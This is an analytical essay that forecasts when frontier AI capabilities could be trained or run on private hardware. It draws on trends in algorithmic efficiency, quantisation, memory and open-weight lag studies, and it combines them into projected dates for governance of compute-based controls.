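Until November 2026, outsiders had to infer the leading companies' progress from finished products. Then *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the pre-training loss of 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

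That doesn't mean algorithmic efficiency is growing seven times as fast, because loss falls both when a company uses more compute and when it uses compute better, and the curve doesn't separate the two. One sceptic, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up pre-training for about two years, then released the accumulated research and unused compute in quick succession. This mundane explanation fits the public record. Spreading the fall over those two years as well gives roughly 0.06 a year, still between two and three times the old rate. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that OpenAI used only a small sample of text and changed how it divides text into tokens during the series.

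Pre-training loss also doesn't measure the gains from post-training. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's response, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pre-training loss. Yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the 2025 common scale. Conversely, METR found no matching acceleration in the index when loss fell suddenly. A forecaster who converted loss directly into capability would have missed the gains of 2024 and 2025 and might now overestimate those of 2026.

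Anthropic's chief science officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. That curve also steepened in 2026. As 机器之心 reports, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had become the main source of growth in capabilities, and that a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that, often much less.

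Kaplan's disclosure means the starting requirement for a 2026 capability may be well below the 10²⁶ FLOP in Ostrovsky's estimate of recent frontier runs. If the requirement is 3 × 10²⁵ and catch-up is tenfold a year, the projected date is about six months earlier. The disclosure also casts doubt on older estimates of catch-up, because outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models. If they did the same for the closed models at the start of Scher's lines, the actual decline was less steep than he calculated.

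Frontier research can still be expensive when each run uses little compute, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps its most important resource. Companies use compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and a follower doesn't have to repeat all of that work.

### A range for projections

For an actor who can use open-weight models or buy a stronger model's outputs, tenfold a year seems a reasonable central catch-up rate for the first two years after a capability appears. This is close to Scher's cleanest long series and the median of Ho and colleagues' direct estimates. A sensible lower case is threefold a year, the historical rate for pre-training. A higher case of thirtyfold allows for Scher's weighted average with its most extreme line removed, plus some acceleration in 2026.

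Forecasts should not hold any of these rates constant for long. At 60-fold a year, the computing needed to train a 2026 frontier model would fall in five years from 10²⁶ FLOP to about 1.3 × 10¹⁷, which one H100 at 40% utilisation could do in about five minutes. Hardly anyone expects that to be possible in 2031. Scale dependence and the short periods behind the fastest estimates are both reasons to use a lower rate from the third year on.

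| Case | First two years | Later years | Total fall over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3-fold a year | 2-fold a year | 72-fold |
| Central | 10-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 2,700-fold |
| Fast | 30-fold a year | 6-fold a year | About 190,000-fold |

The later rates come from Patel and Han's small-scale experiments (twofold), the 2024 pre-training estimate (threefold) and the 2025 frontier estimate (sixfold). The switch to these rates after two years is a judgement, since few data series are long enough to show when catch-up slows. For someone training from scratch with public data and methods but no teacher model, the computing needed should fall about twofold a year throughout, with a range of 1.5 to 3.

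These factors apply to training compute, so they help estimate how soon someone with a modest cluster could train a model of a given capability. Someone who downloads that model needs only enough memory and speed to run it, and those requirements depend on how quickly the model size needed to reach a given score falls.

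## Estimating when a capable model runs on private hardware

When someone runs a downloaded model at home, the computer's memory capacity determines which models fit, and its memory bandwidth determines how fast they generate text. Arithmetic speed and electricity are seldom the limit for a single conversation.

### What fits in memory

A model with 40 billion parameters would need 80 gigabytes with 16-bit weights. *Quantisation* shrinks the file by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values. Four bits can distinguish 16 values, and each group of weights needs a few extra bits to record its scale, so Epoch AI assumes an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the models that fit the largest MacBook, gives a matching figure of 63 gigabytes for the 117 billion parameters of GPT-OSS-120B. It estimates that rounding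 lowers the accuracy of ordinary 4-bit models by 1 to 3 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

Memory also has to hold the *key-value cache*. Each new token depends on all the text before it, and the software stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. Epoch AI allows 6.6 GiB for 8,000 tokens (one GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes), which is a little under a megabyte per token. The whole requirement is

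memory needed = weights + key-value cache + software overhead

An RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes equal 29.8 GiB. With 2 GiB of overhead, the room left for weights is

29.8 − 6.6 − 2 = 21.2 GiB = 22.8 × 10⁹ bytes

Dividing by 0.54 gives 42 billion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 40 billion. But models that reason at length can average 20,000 tokens per output, which increases the cache to about 15 GiB. That leaves 12.8 GiB for the weights, enough for about 25 billion parameters, or two-fifths fewer than with shorter outputs.

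The table applies the same formula to other private machines, counting overhead once per card. It slightly overestimates what the larger machines can run because bigger models tend to need bigger caches.

| Equipment | Usable memory | Largest 4-bit model, 8,000 tokens | Largest 4-bit model, 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, 24 GB | 22.4 GiB | 27 billion parameters | 11 billion |
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | 29.8 GiB | 42 billion | 25 billion |
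| Two RTX 5090s | 59.6 GiB | 97 billion | 81 billion |
| Computer with 128 GB of unified memory | 119 GiB | 220 billion | 203 billion |

Both main assumptions can change. Some users store weights at fewer than 4 bits per parameter. The MacBook article describes a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, that takes 80.8 gigabytes, or about 2.3 bits per parameter. Its maker rounded most of the weights to roughly 2 bits and kept the most sensitive ones at 8. Newer designs also need smaller caches. The model card *Kimi K3* describes a very large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Of its 93 layers, 69 use a kind of attention whose stored state stays the same size however long the text becomes. If small models adopt such designs, the 25 billion figure will be too low.

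### How fast a home machine writes

Since the machine reads the active weights once per token, its speed has a simple ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

A 4-bit model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 40 gigabytes of memory, all of which must be read to generate each token. Apple's M4 Max reads 546 gigabytes per second, so it can generate at most 13.7 tokens per second with that model, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports 8 to 12. In a long conversation, the machine also has to read the key-value cache for each token, which is one reason speed on these laptops falls by 30 to 50% beyond about 10,000 tokens.

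A *mixture-of-experts* model raises this ceiling because it reads only some of its weights for each token. Most of the network consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them each time. GPT-OSS-120B uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token, and the M4 Max runs it at 40 to 60 tokens per second. The formula would allow about 200, so other work takes up most of the time when there are this few weights to read.

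The difference is large on a modest machine. The blog post *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good* compares two Qwen models on a home computer that holds part of each model in ordinary memory. A mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, generates 35 to 40 tokens per second. A *dense* model, which uses all its 27 billion parameters for every token, generates about 4.5, which the computer's owner finds barely usable. The dense model reads nine times as many weights per token and runs eight or nine times slower, roughly as the formula predicts.

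Mixture-of-experts models save time by reading only some of their weights for each token, but they must keep all of them in memory because the next token may use any of the experts. *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token, selecting 16 of its 896 experts. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, the weights take up about 1.5 terabytes. Holding them requires at least six Nvidia B300 chips, and six chips draw 6.6 kilowatts, excluding the rest of the server.

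A model can run on a machine with too little memory to hold it if the software fetches the weights from a drive as it needs them. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, July 2026) describes a program that ran a 1.5-terabyte model with 25 gigabytes of memory, though slowly. Kimi K3 needs about 56 gigabytes of weights per token. A fast drive that delivers 10 gigabytes per second would take roughly 5.6 seconds to supply them, so an output of 20,000 tokens would take about 31 hours. Keeping often-used experts in memory would help, but not enough to make such a machine practical for most work.

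A forecast should therefore set a minimum speed as well as a device. The MacBook article counts a model as usable at 5 tokens per second or more. At 5 tokens per second, a 20,000-token output takes 67 minutes, which is tolerable for a single hard question but not for an agent that must take hundreds of steps. With a lower minimum, nearly every open-weight model already counts as running on private hardware.

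### The lag on a single gaming card

Epoch AI's August 2025 analysis is the most direct measurement of the access lag. The researchers used the memory formula to set a size limit of 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was Nvidia's best gaming card, and 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it. They collected scores for the best open models under the limit and for the best models of any kind, fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time, and measured the average distance between the lines in months.

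| Measure | What it consists of | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Average of several tests | 6.3 months |

One pair of models illustrates these lags. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index. Nearly eight months later, in late July 2025, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that scored 53 and fits on one gaming graphics card.

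The four results are not fully independent, because the Intelligence Index includes the other two tests in its average. They effectively show a lag of about seven months on exam questions and about a year in users' preferences. The year-long lag is probably closer to practical use, because although developers try to tune small models to the varied requests of real users, this is harder than tuning them to a particular benchmark.

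Small models also improved faster on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 at the frontier. If both rates continued, small models would eventually overtake the frontier, which is impossible because the frontier includes the best model of any size. The faster rate must therefore be temporary, so it is a poor reason to expect the lag to disappear.

Three features of the study make the lag look shorter than it is for someone at home. The first is that most of the scores for open models come from Artificial Analysis, which tests full-precision versions in data centres, while the size limit assumes 4-bit weights. Using 4-bit weights loses 1 to 3 points, or about a month of progress at most, since frontier scores on the index rose by about 2.6 points a month between May 2024 and August 2025. The second, benchmark tuning, has a larger effect and is discussed below. The third, the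 cache assumption, may matter most, because many of the best small models in the sample have 30 to 33 billion parameters and reason at length. They fit under the 40-billion limit but not under the 25-billion limit for long outputs, so a home user would have to cut the reasoning short, compress the cache or move part of the model to slower memory.

Other choices make the lag look longer. The study excludes models that fit on the card only if their weights are rounded more coarsely or partly stored elsewhere, and Epoch AI expects that including them would shorten the lag modestly. It also penalises mixture-of-experts models, which perform worse than dense models with the same total number of parameters.

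Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, included no repeat of this study as of late November 2026, but the data behind another study in the list allow a rough update. Epoch AI scores the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model, released on February 25, 2026, at 144.9 on its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level by April 16, 2025, with a score of 147.3, so the lag was at least ten months. This is only one model, with an error margin of several points, but it gives no sign that the lag has shortened since 2025.

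### The lag for open-weight models of any size

A capability reaches a gaming card in two steps. Someone has to publish the weights of a model that has it, and then someone has to fit it into a smaller model. Researchers measure the first step more often.

For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which no closed model was significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three in its study covering 2023 to October 2025. The test is lenient because it counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled datasets. Requiring a strictly higher score lengthens the gap to six months.

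*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap depends on the measurement date, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out. Launch gaps in earlier years were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, so there is no obvious trend.

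Most of these scores come from public tests, whose questions developers can see. *How far behind are open models?* compares 9 public benchmarks with 8 private ones and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public set and 8 to 10 on the private set. This suggests that public test scores understate the lag of open models by about four months. If the same correction applies to models on a gaming card, the range of 6 to 12 months becomes 10 to 16. The correction could well be larger for small models, which Epoch AI suspects are tuned more heavily to benchmarks.

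Raschka and Epoch AI both note that companies also keep some of their strongest models private. The lag before a capability reaches private hardware is therefore shorter when counted from public release than from when the capability first appeared inside a company. If the company warns defenders during the private period, they have more time to prepare for misuse by outsiders.

### Useful answers per watt

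The lag studies compare small models with a moving frontier. Saad-Falcon and colleagues instead measured how much of a fixed workload home equipment could handle, using more than a million queries. About half the queries came from real ChatGPT conversations, most of the rest from a collection of reasoning problems, and the remainder from two academic tests. For each year, the researchers paired the best local model with what they considered the best local hardware. A chat answer counted as successful if a judge model rated it at least as good as a much larger open model's answer.

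| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Hardware | Quadro RTX 6000 | RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Successful answers | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Successes per watt | 0.00079 | 0.00180 | 0.00418 |
| Implied average power | 293 W | 271 W | 171 W |

The last row follows from the two above it. Accuracy per watt rose by a factor of 5.3 because the share of successful answers rose by a factor of 3.1, which the researchers credit to better models, and the power drawn by home equipment fell by a factor of 1.7, which they credit to hardware. Better models therefore contributed more to the gain than better chips.

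Neither factor is safe to extrapolate. The success rate is already 71.3% and cannot exceed 100%, so the models' contribution can grow by at most another factor of 1.4. The hardware factor depends on the choice of machines. Nvidia's data sheet for the 2023 entry, the Quadro RTX 6000, dates from 2019, so the comparison covers more than two years of hardware progress. The 2025 entry relies on a machine with enough memory for 63 gigabytes of weights, more than any gaming card has.

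These queries are also mostly single questions, which are easier than most dangerous uses, though Saad-Falcon and colleagues report similar patterns in a smaller test of multi-step tasks. On academic questions, picking the best local model for each query succeeded more than 93% of the time in the humanities and creative fields but only about 60% in technical fields such as engineering. Progress from 2023 to 2025 was markedly slower on the hardest reasoning problems than on easier ones. A hard technical capability is therefore likely to arrive later than the averages suggest.

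### Models shrink faster than memory grows

The largest open-weight models take up a terabyte or more. For a gaming card to hold one, its memory would have to double five times, from 32 gigabytes to one terabyte. That would take 20 years at the four-year doubling time for gaming cards, or about 16 years at the 3.3-year doubling time for Nvidia's data-centre cards. Unified memory gives buyers more capacity sooner, but most of that gain has already happened. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the largest MacBook had 128 gigabytes in both May 2024 and May 2026, despite two new generations of chips.

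During those two years, the highest Intelligence Index score among open-weight models that the laptop could run rose from 10 to 47. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months and projects a score of about 75 by May 2027. The comparison with Moore's law is shaky, because a score of 20 on a set of tests doesn't mean twice the capability of a score of 10. But since memory stayed fixed and bandwidth rose by only half, nearly all the improvement must have come from better models and better compression.

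In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) measured how quickly the model size needed to reach a given score shrank. Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, downloaded results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face and averaged each model's scores on six tests. For each date and each of five score levels, he took the models that scored above that level and recorded the size that a quarter of them fell below. The size needed for a score of 35% dropped about tenfold in a year, and the sizes for the other levels also dropped by large amounts.

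The data are older than the paper. Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the tenfold drop mostly describes 2024. The highest score on it was 52%, so the curves describe middling models, not the frontier. Users also upload many modified copies of popular small models, and each copy that passes the score level pulls the lower quarter down, even if it adds nothing new. Tenfold a year is probably near the top of the plausible range.

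The catch-up rate for training compute gives an independent estimate of how fast models of a given capability shrink. Training compute is proportional to parameters (N) times training tokens (D), or N² × (D/N). In the central case, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year. If developers kept the ratio of data to parameters constant, N would fall by the square root of ten, or 3.2-fold, a year. But Epoch AI finds that the ratio of data to active parameters in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, N² must fall 31-fold a year, and N about 5.6-fold.

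Comparing two models from the MacBook article gives a similar rate. GPT-OSS-120B, from August 2025, scored 33 on the index with 63 gigabytes of weights. Gemma 4 31B, released eight months later, scored 39 with 17 gigabytes. Memory fell 3.7-fold between them, or about sevenfold a year. The three estimates support a central rate of five- or sixfold a year, with a range from three- to tenfold. The upper part of the range will be hard to sustain, since developers already train on about 20 times as much data per parameter as the standard 2022 rule recommends.

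At these rates, memory growth hardly affects the date. An RTX 5090 with a short cache has room for 22.8 gigabytes of weights, so a one-terabyte model has to shrink 44-fold to fit. At 5.6-fold a year, this takes 2.2 years, or 2.0 years if gaming-card memory also doubles every four years. Leaving out memory growth therefore makes the forecast about ten weeks too late. A forecast based on memory growth alone would be more than a decade too late.

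Two years is still much longer than the lag Epoch AI measured on the same class of card. This seems to be because the first model to reach a capability is rarely as small as it could be. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion parameters. A year after the June 2023 version, Google's Gemma 2 27B beat it on GPQA-Diamond and LM Arena with a sixty-seventh of the parameters. DeepSeek V4 Flash and the dense Qwen3.6 27B came out two days apart in April 2026 and scored 47 and 46, although DeepSeek's model needs 81 gigabytes on a laptop and Qwen's needs 15. Companies racing to reach a level first have little reason to make the model compact. The steady shrinkage rate applies after that initial excess size is gone.

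Some capabilities probably take longer to reach small models than gains in test scores do. A smaller file can hold fewer facts, and the home user with the two Qwen models finds that they contain less knowledge of many subjects than models with close to a trillion parameters. Search tools make up for much of that. But where the necessary knowledge is obscure or hard to find online, a small model may stay weak for longer, and the two-year estimate would fit better than the shorter lag.

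### Uses that need more than one machine

Someone with a capable model at home still has to generate enough tokens to do harm. Puri estimated how much computing past campaigns would have needed if AI models had produced the content. He took documented cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and faked images, broke each into pieces of text, audio or pictures, and measured the computing needed per piece on a V100, Nvidia's data-centre chip from 2017. Because the size and number of pieces were uncertain, he ran many simulations with different values. Most of the resulting range fell within the capacity of a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, and the capacity of ten V100s exceeded even the upper estimates.

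The simulation covers only the computing and assumes that the campaigns would otherwise work. Puri used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models of this size could carry out all the campaigns successfully. He cites experiments in which people rated or believed such models' output. These are good evidence that the models can write short persuasive texts, but much weaker evidence that they can sustain long deceptions. The campaigns also need little reasoning per item, so the results do not carry over to tasks such as finding a new flaw in a well-defended program.

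Harder tasks increasingly depend on *inference scaling*, meaning longer reasoning and more attempts or agents in parallel. Private hardware is badly placed for both.

Epoch AI found that the average length of reasoning models' outputs was growing fivefold a year. Memory bandwidth on the top MacBook rose from 400 to 614 gigabytes per second between late 2023 and early 2026, or about 20% a year. At these rates, if home users had to match the longer outputs with a model of the same size, the time per answer would roughly quadruple every year. The switch to mixture-of-experts models offset this for a while by cutting the bytes read per token more than tenfold, but designers can't repeat that reduction indefinitely.

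Memory limits how many conversations a gaming card can serve at once. Data centres serve many together, which saves energy. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, serving 64 queries together gave 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per joule as serving one. A gaming card has enough spare computing power to serve several conversations, but each one needs its own cache in memory. With Qwen3.6 27B loaded, an RTX 5090 has about 13.8 GiB left, enough for two caches of 6.6 GiB. A job that takes 1,000 agents one day in a data centre would therefore take this card well over a year, even if it generated text for each conversation as fast as the data centre did.

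In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. If tokens cost about $3 per million, $1,000 buys some 330 million of them. A home machine writing 40 tokens per second would need about three months to produce that many, by which time most users would have the update. The actual time would be shorter, because part of the $1,000 pays for reading text, which is much faster than writing it. Anyone can download the model's weights, but attackers who can rent or own many chips are more likely to finish in time.

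This constraint is weaker when there is no deadline. Someone who steals old files or studies equipment that its owners never update can leave a machine running for months. Several machines can share a job that divides into separate attempts, so a group with twenty gaming cards has twenty times the capacity of one card and may attract no attention. Distillation can also shorten the search needed for problems of a known type. Puri adds that damage doesn't always grow with the amount of computing. He cites an automated campaign of perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 posts around the Brexit vote, a modest amount of text for one machine.

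The lag in a forecast should therefore depend on how much inference the use requires. For tasks that a model can finish in one answer or a short exchange, the corrected range of 10 to 16 months is reasonable. Long tasks for a single agent need a longer lag. Osman expects an RTX 5090 to match GLM 5.2 after roughly 18 months, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found GLM 5.2 to be four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills. Adding the two gives a lag of about two years. We can't yet forecast when private hardware will support uses that depend on thousands of agents working at once, because the number of agents a data centre can run keeps growing faster than the number a home can.

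## Combining the trends into a projected date

A person can get a capability onto private hardware by training a model that has it or by running a model that someone else has trained. For training, the projected date is when the compute the capability requires, which falls every year, equals the compute a private actor can supply, which rises. For running an existing model, it is the date the capability appears at the frontier plus the access lag.

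### The formula for training

Let t be the number of years from now. If the requirement falls by a constant factor each year and the supply grows by a constant factor, then

requirement after t years = R₀ / a^t

supply after t years = A₀ × g^t

The two are equal when (a × g)^t = R₀ / A₀. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln(R₀ / A₀) / (ln a + ln g)

| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
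| R₀ | Compute needed today to train a model with the capability, in FLOP | Estimated training compute of the first model that had it |
| a | Factor by which that requirement falls each year | Catch-up rate in algorithmic efficiency |
| A₀ | Compute the actor can put into one training run today, in FLOP | Speed of the chips, utilisation and running time |
| g | Factor by which the actor's compute grows each year | Energy efficiency if power is the limit, price-performance if money is |

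For a frontier capability of 2026, R₀ is about 10²⁶ FLOP. A household circuit that powers H100-class chips for 90 days supplies 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the requirement is 12,800 times the supply. Power is the limit here, so g is 1.40, the growth in chip efficiency. If software stands still, a is 1, its logarithm is zero, and

t = 9.46 / 0.336 = 28 years

If the requirement falls sixfold a year,

t = 9.46 / (1.79 + 0.336) = 4.4 years

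A buyer may instead be limited by a fixed budget. Two H100s cost about $52,000 and do 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. For this buyer g is 1.49, the yearly growth in performance per dollar that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. The price of the chips doesn't affect the date, because g is how much more the same sum buys each year.

| Fall in requirement per year (a) | Basis | Household circuit | Two H100s |
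|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hardware alone | 28 years | 24 years |
| 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 6.6 years | 6.5 years |
| 6-fold | Frontier estimate by Ho and colleagues | 4.4 years | 4.4 years |
| 16-fold | Median in MIRI's catch-up study | 3.0 years | 3.1 years |
| 60-fold | Weighted average in the same study | 2.1 years | 2.2 years |

Counting from December 2026, the household dates run from early 2029 to 2055, or to mid-2033 if software improves at all quickly. These dates mark only when a household could do the required computation. It would also need suitable data, working code and someone who knows how to use them.

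### Which inputs move the date

If only hardware improves, the household waits four years longer than the buyer. With a sixfold fall in the requirement, the household and the buyer reach their dates about a week apart, so it hardly matters whether power or money is the limit. The efficiency trend matters a little more. The household waits 4.9 years if efficiency grows 13% a year, as it did at 16 bits between the H100 and the B300, and 4.2 years if it grows 55% a year, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's best chips.

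Errors in the starting values also change the projected date less than one might expect. If R₀ or A₀ is wrong by a factor of k, the date moves by ln k / (ln a + ln g) years. A tenfold error moves it by about 13 months when a is 6, compared with nearly seven years when only the hardware improves.

The value of R₀ is in dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, while Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) took the disclosure to mean that unmonitored computing may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if it isn't already. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more. For a household, the disagreement shifts the date by only about half a year either way. At a sixfold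 rate, an R₀ of 3 × 10²⁵ brings the date forward by seven months, and 3 × 10²⁶ delays it by six.

The catch-up rate has by far the largest effect, though each further increase matters less. Going from threefold to sixfold a year brings the household's date forward by more than two years, while going from 16-fold to 60-fold brings it forward by less than one. Barnett uses the same range of 3 to 60 and suggests that compute-based controls would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. An RTX 4090 can do about 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. If the speed of gaming cards doubles every two and a half years, one card could train a model at today's 10²⁶ FLOP level 8.3 years from now with a threefold catch-up rate, or 2.6 years from now with a 60-fold rate.

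### Rates from two years of data, gaps of four orders of magnitude

The formula assumes that *a* stays constant until the lines meet. In the sixfold case, better software has to cut the requirement about 2,900-fold, from 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²² FLOP. The most trustworthy of MIRI's longer data series, for a score of 20 on the Intelligence Index, covers a fall of only about 150-fold over 28 months. A household projection therefore extends the trend to budgets far below any at which anyone has observed it.

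Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a rough check on long extrapolations by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. The two designs look too similar for better algorithms to explain such a difference. Better data and scale-dependent methods probably explain much of the measured gain.

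Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in compute, more than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms. Compute budgets for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year over the period researchers studied, so gains that depended on scale would have looked like steady improvement over time. A household's budget starts small and grows 1.4-fold a year, so if this explanation is right, the measured rate overstates how much a household would gain from better algorithms.

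*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version in algebra. Capability equals training compute T multiplied by algorithm quality A, but only while A is smaller than T. Beyond that point, better algorithms add nothing and capability stays at T². A household would then soon stop benefiting from better software and would need more compute of its own to gain capability, so the projected date would again depend on hardware trends. The paper also gives a reason to doubt this outcome, since researchers short of compute might work on algorithms for small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

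A simple correction is to let the catch-up rate drop after two years. In the central case, the requirement falls tenfold a year for the first two years and threefold a year after that. The household closes most of the gap in the first two years, when it gains (10 × 1.40)² = 196-fold. Closing the remaining 65-fold gap takes another 2.9 years, for a total of 4.9 years. The slow case (threefold, then twofold) gives 8.4 years, and the fast case (30-fold, then sixfold) gives 2.9 years.

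A household with no stronger model to learn from waits longer, needing 9.2 years if algorithms improve twofold a year. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that algorithms alone improve only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed, and at that rate the household would need 11.7 years. Epoch AI's essay on software progress warns that novices might have enough compute to train a model themselves "shortly after" frontier models become good enough to help them make biological weapons. In the central case, a novice limited to a household circuit would reach that point about five years after frontier models do.

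### The date for running a model

Few people will need to train anything if they can download a finished model. For them,

date of private use = frontier date + access lag, if someone releases or leaks the weights

The measured lag already includes the effects of better chips and smaller models, so this calculation omits a and g. At a lag of 10 to 16 months, a capability that became public in December 2026 would reach a gaming card between October 2027 and April 2028. For long tasks done by a single agent, the lag is about two years, so the date is late 2028. If the capability doesn't exist yet, the forecaster first needs to estimate a range of dates for its arrival at the frontier. With the 10-to-16-month lag, an arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2029 would put private use between spring 2028 and autumn 2030.

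Prices give a rough check on the lag. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. If a frontier model needs about three dozen data-centre chips to run, the computing required has to fall 36-fold before one card is enough. If it falls as fast as prices, that takes 1.6 to 2.2 years, close to the lag for long tasks. The true lag may be somewhat longer, because part of the fall in price comes from competition between providers, which doesn't reduce the computing a home machine needs.

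The same arithmetic gives a date for uses that need a fixed number of agents. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, combines 1.5-fold annual growth in hardware with a threefold gain in inference efficiency and concludes that the computing cost of a fixed workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. A job for 1,000 agents needs 500 times the capacity of a gaming card that can serve two. If capacity grew fourfold a year, the job would fit on one card in 4.5 years. This estimate is probably optimistic, because memory limits how many agents a card can serve and memory improves slowly.

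All these dates depend on the weights becoming available. The studies that measured the lag covered capabilities with a published model, so they contain no information about a capability that every developer keeps closed. Barnett considers the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, and Pilz and colleagues add that competitors, states or major terrorist groups might steal such a model. The stolen model would at first be too large for private hardware, but the thief could run it on a small server and train a smaller model on its outputs.

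The organisation that publishes the weights doesn't have to be a leading company either. A group with 1,000 H100s, worth about $26 million at the price above, can do 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. At a tenfold catch-up rate, it would match a 10²⁶ FLOP model in 1.3 years, or in ten months if the true requirement is 3 × 10²⁵. If it then published the weights, home users would only have to wait for a version that fits their machines. The concern on LessWrong about unmonitored compute is much more plausible for a group of this size than for a household.

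### A distribution in place of a date

A single date suggests more precision than the inputs allow, and the simplest improvement is to put a range through the formula. In Epoch AI's essay on software progress, Anson Ho gives a personal best guess of tenfold a year for training software, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. At constant rates, this puts the household date 3.6 years away, with a range of 2.2 to 9.2. The interval for the rate is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, since 10 is five times 2 and 50 is five times 10, but the range of dates is lopsided. Progress at the slow end of the interval would delay the date by 5.6 years, while progress at the fast end would bring it forward by only 1.4. A few very late dates can dominate the average of such a distribution, so it is safer to report the median and a range.

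Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, a tool for estimating when transformative AI might arrive, treats its inputs this way. It starts from a rate of algorithmic progress of 2.5-fold a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), with an 80% interval of 1.8- to sixfold. That rate comes from image recognition, so the tool multiplies it by another uncertain factor to allow for differences between fields. A forecast about a dangerous capability needs a similar adjustment, because most catch-up rates come from general benchmarks, and the compute needed to find software flaws, for example, may fall faster or more slowly.

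Forecasters usually run such calculations thousands of times with random inputs, but a small table can show the principle. It combines the slow, central and fast software cases with starting gaps between requirement and supply of 1,280, 12,800 and 128,000. This range allows generously for errors in R₀ and in what a home machine can achieve. A common shortcut gives each input's low and high cases a probability of 30% each and its central case 40%. If the two inputs are independent, the probability of each combination is the product of their probabilities.

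| Starting gap | Slow software | Central software | Fast software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280-fold | 6.2 years (9%) | 3.3 years (12%) | 1.9 years (9%) |
| 12,800-fold | 8.4 years (12%) | 4.9 years (16%) | 2.9 years (12%) |
| 128,000-fold | 10.6 years (9%) | 6.5 years (12%) | 4.0 years (9%) |

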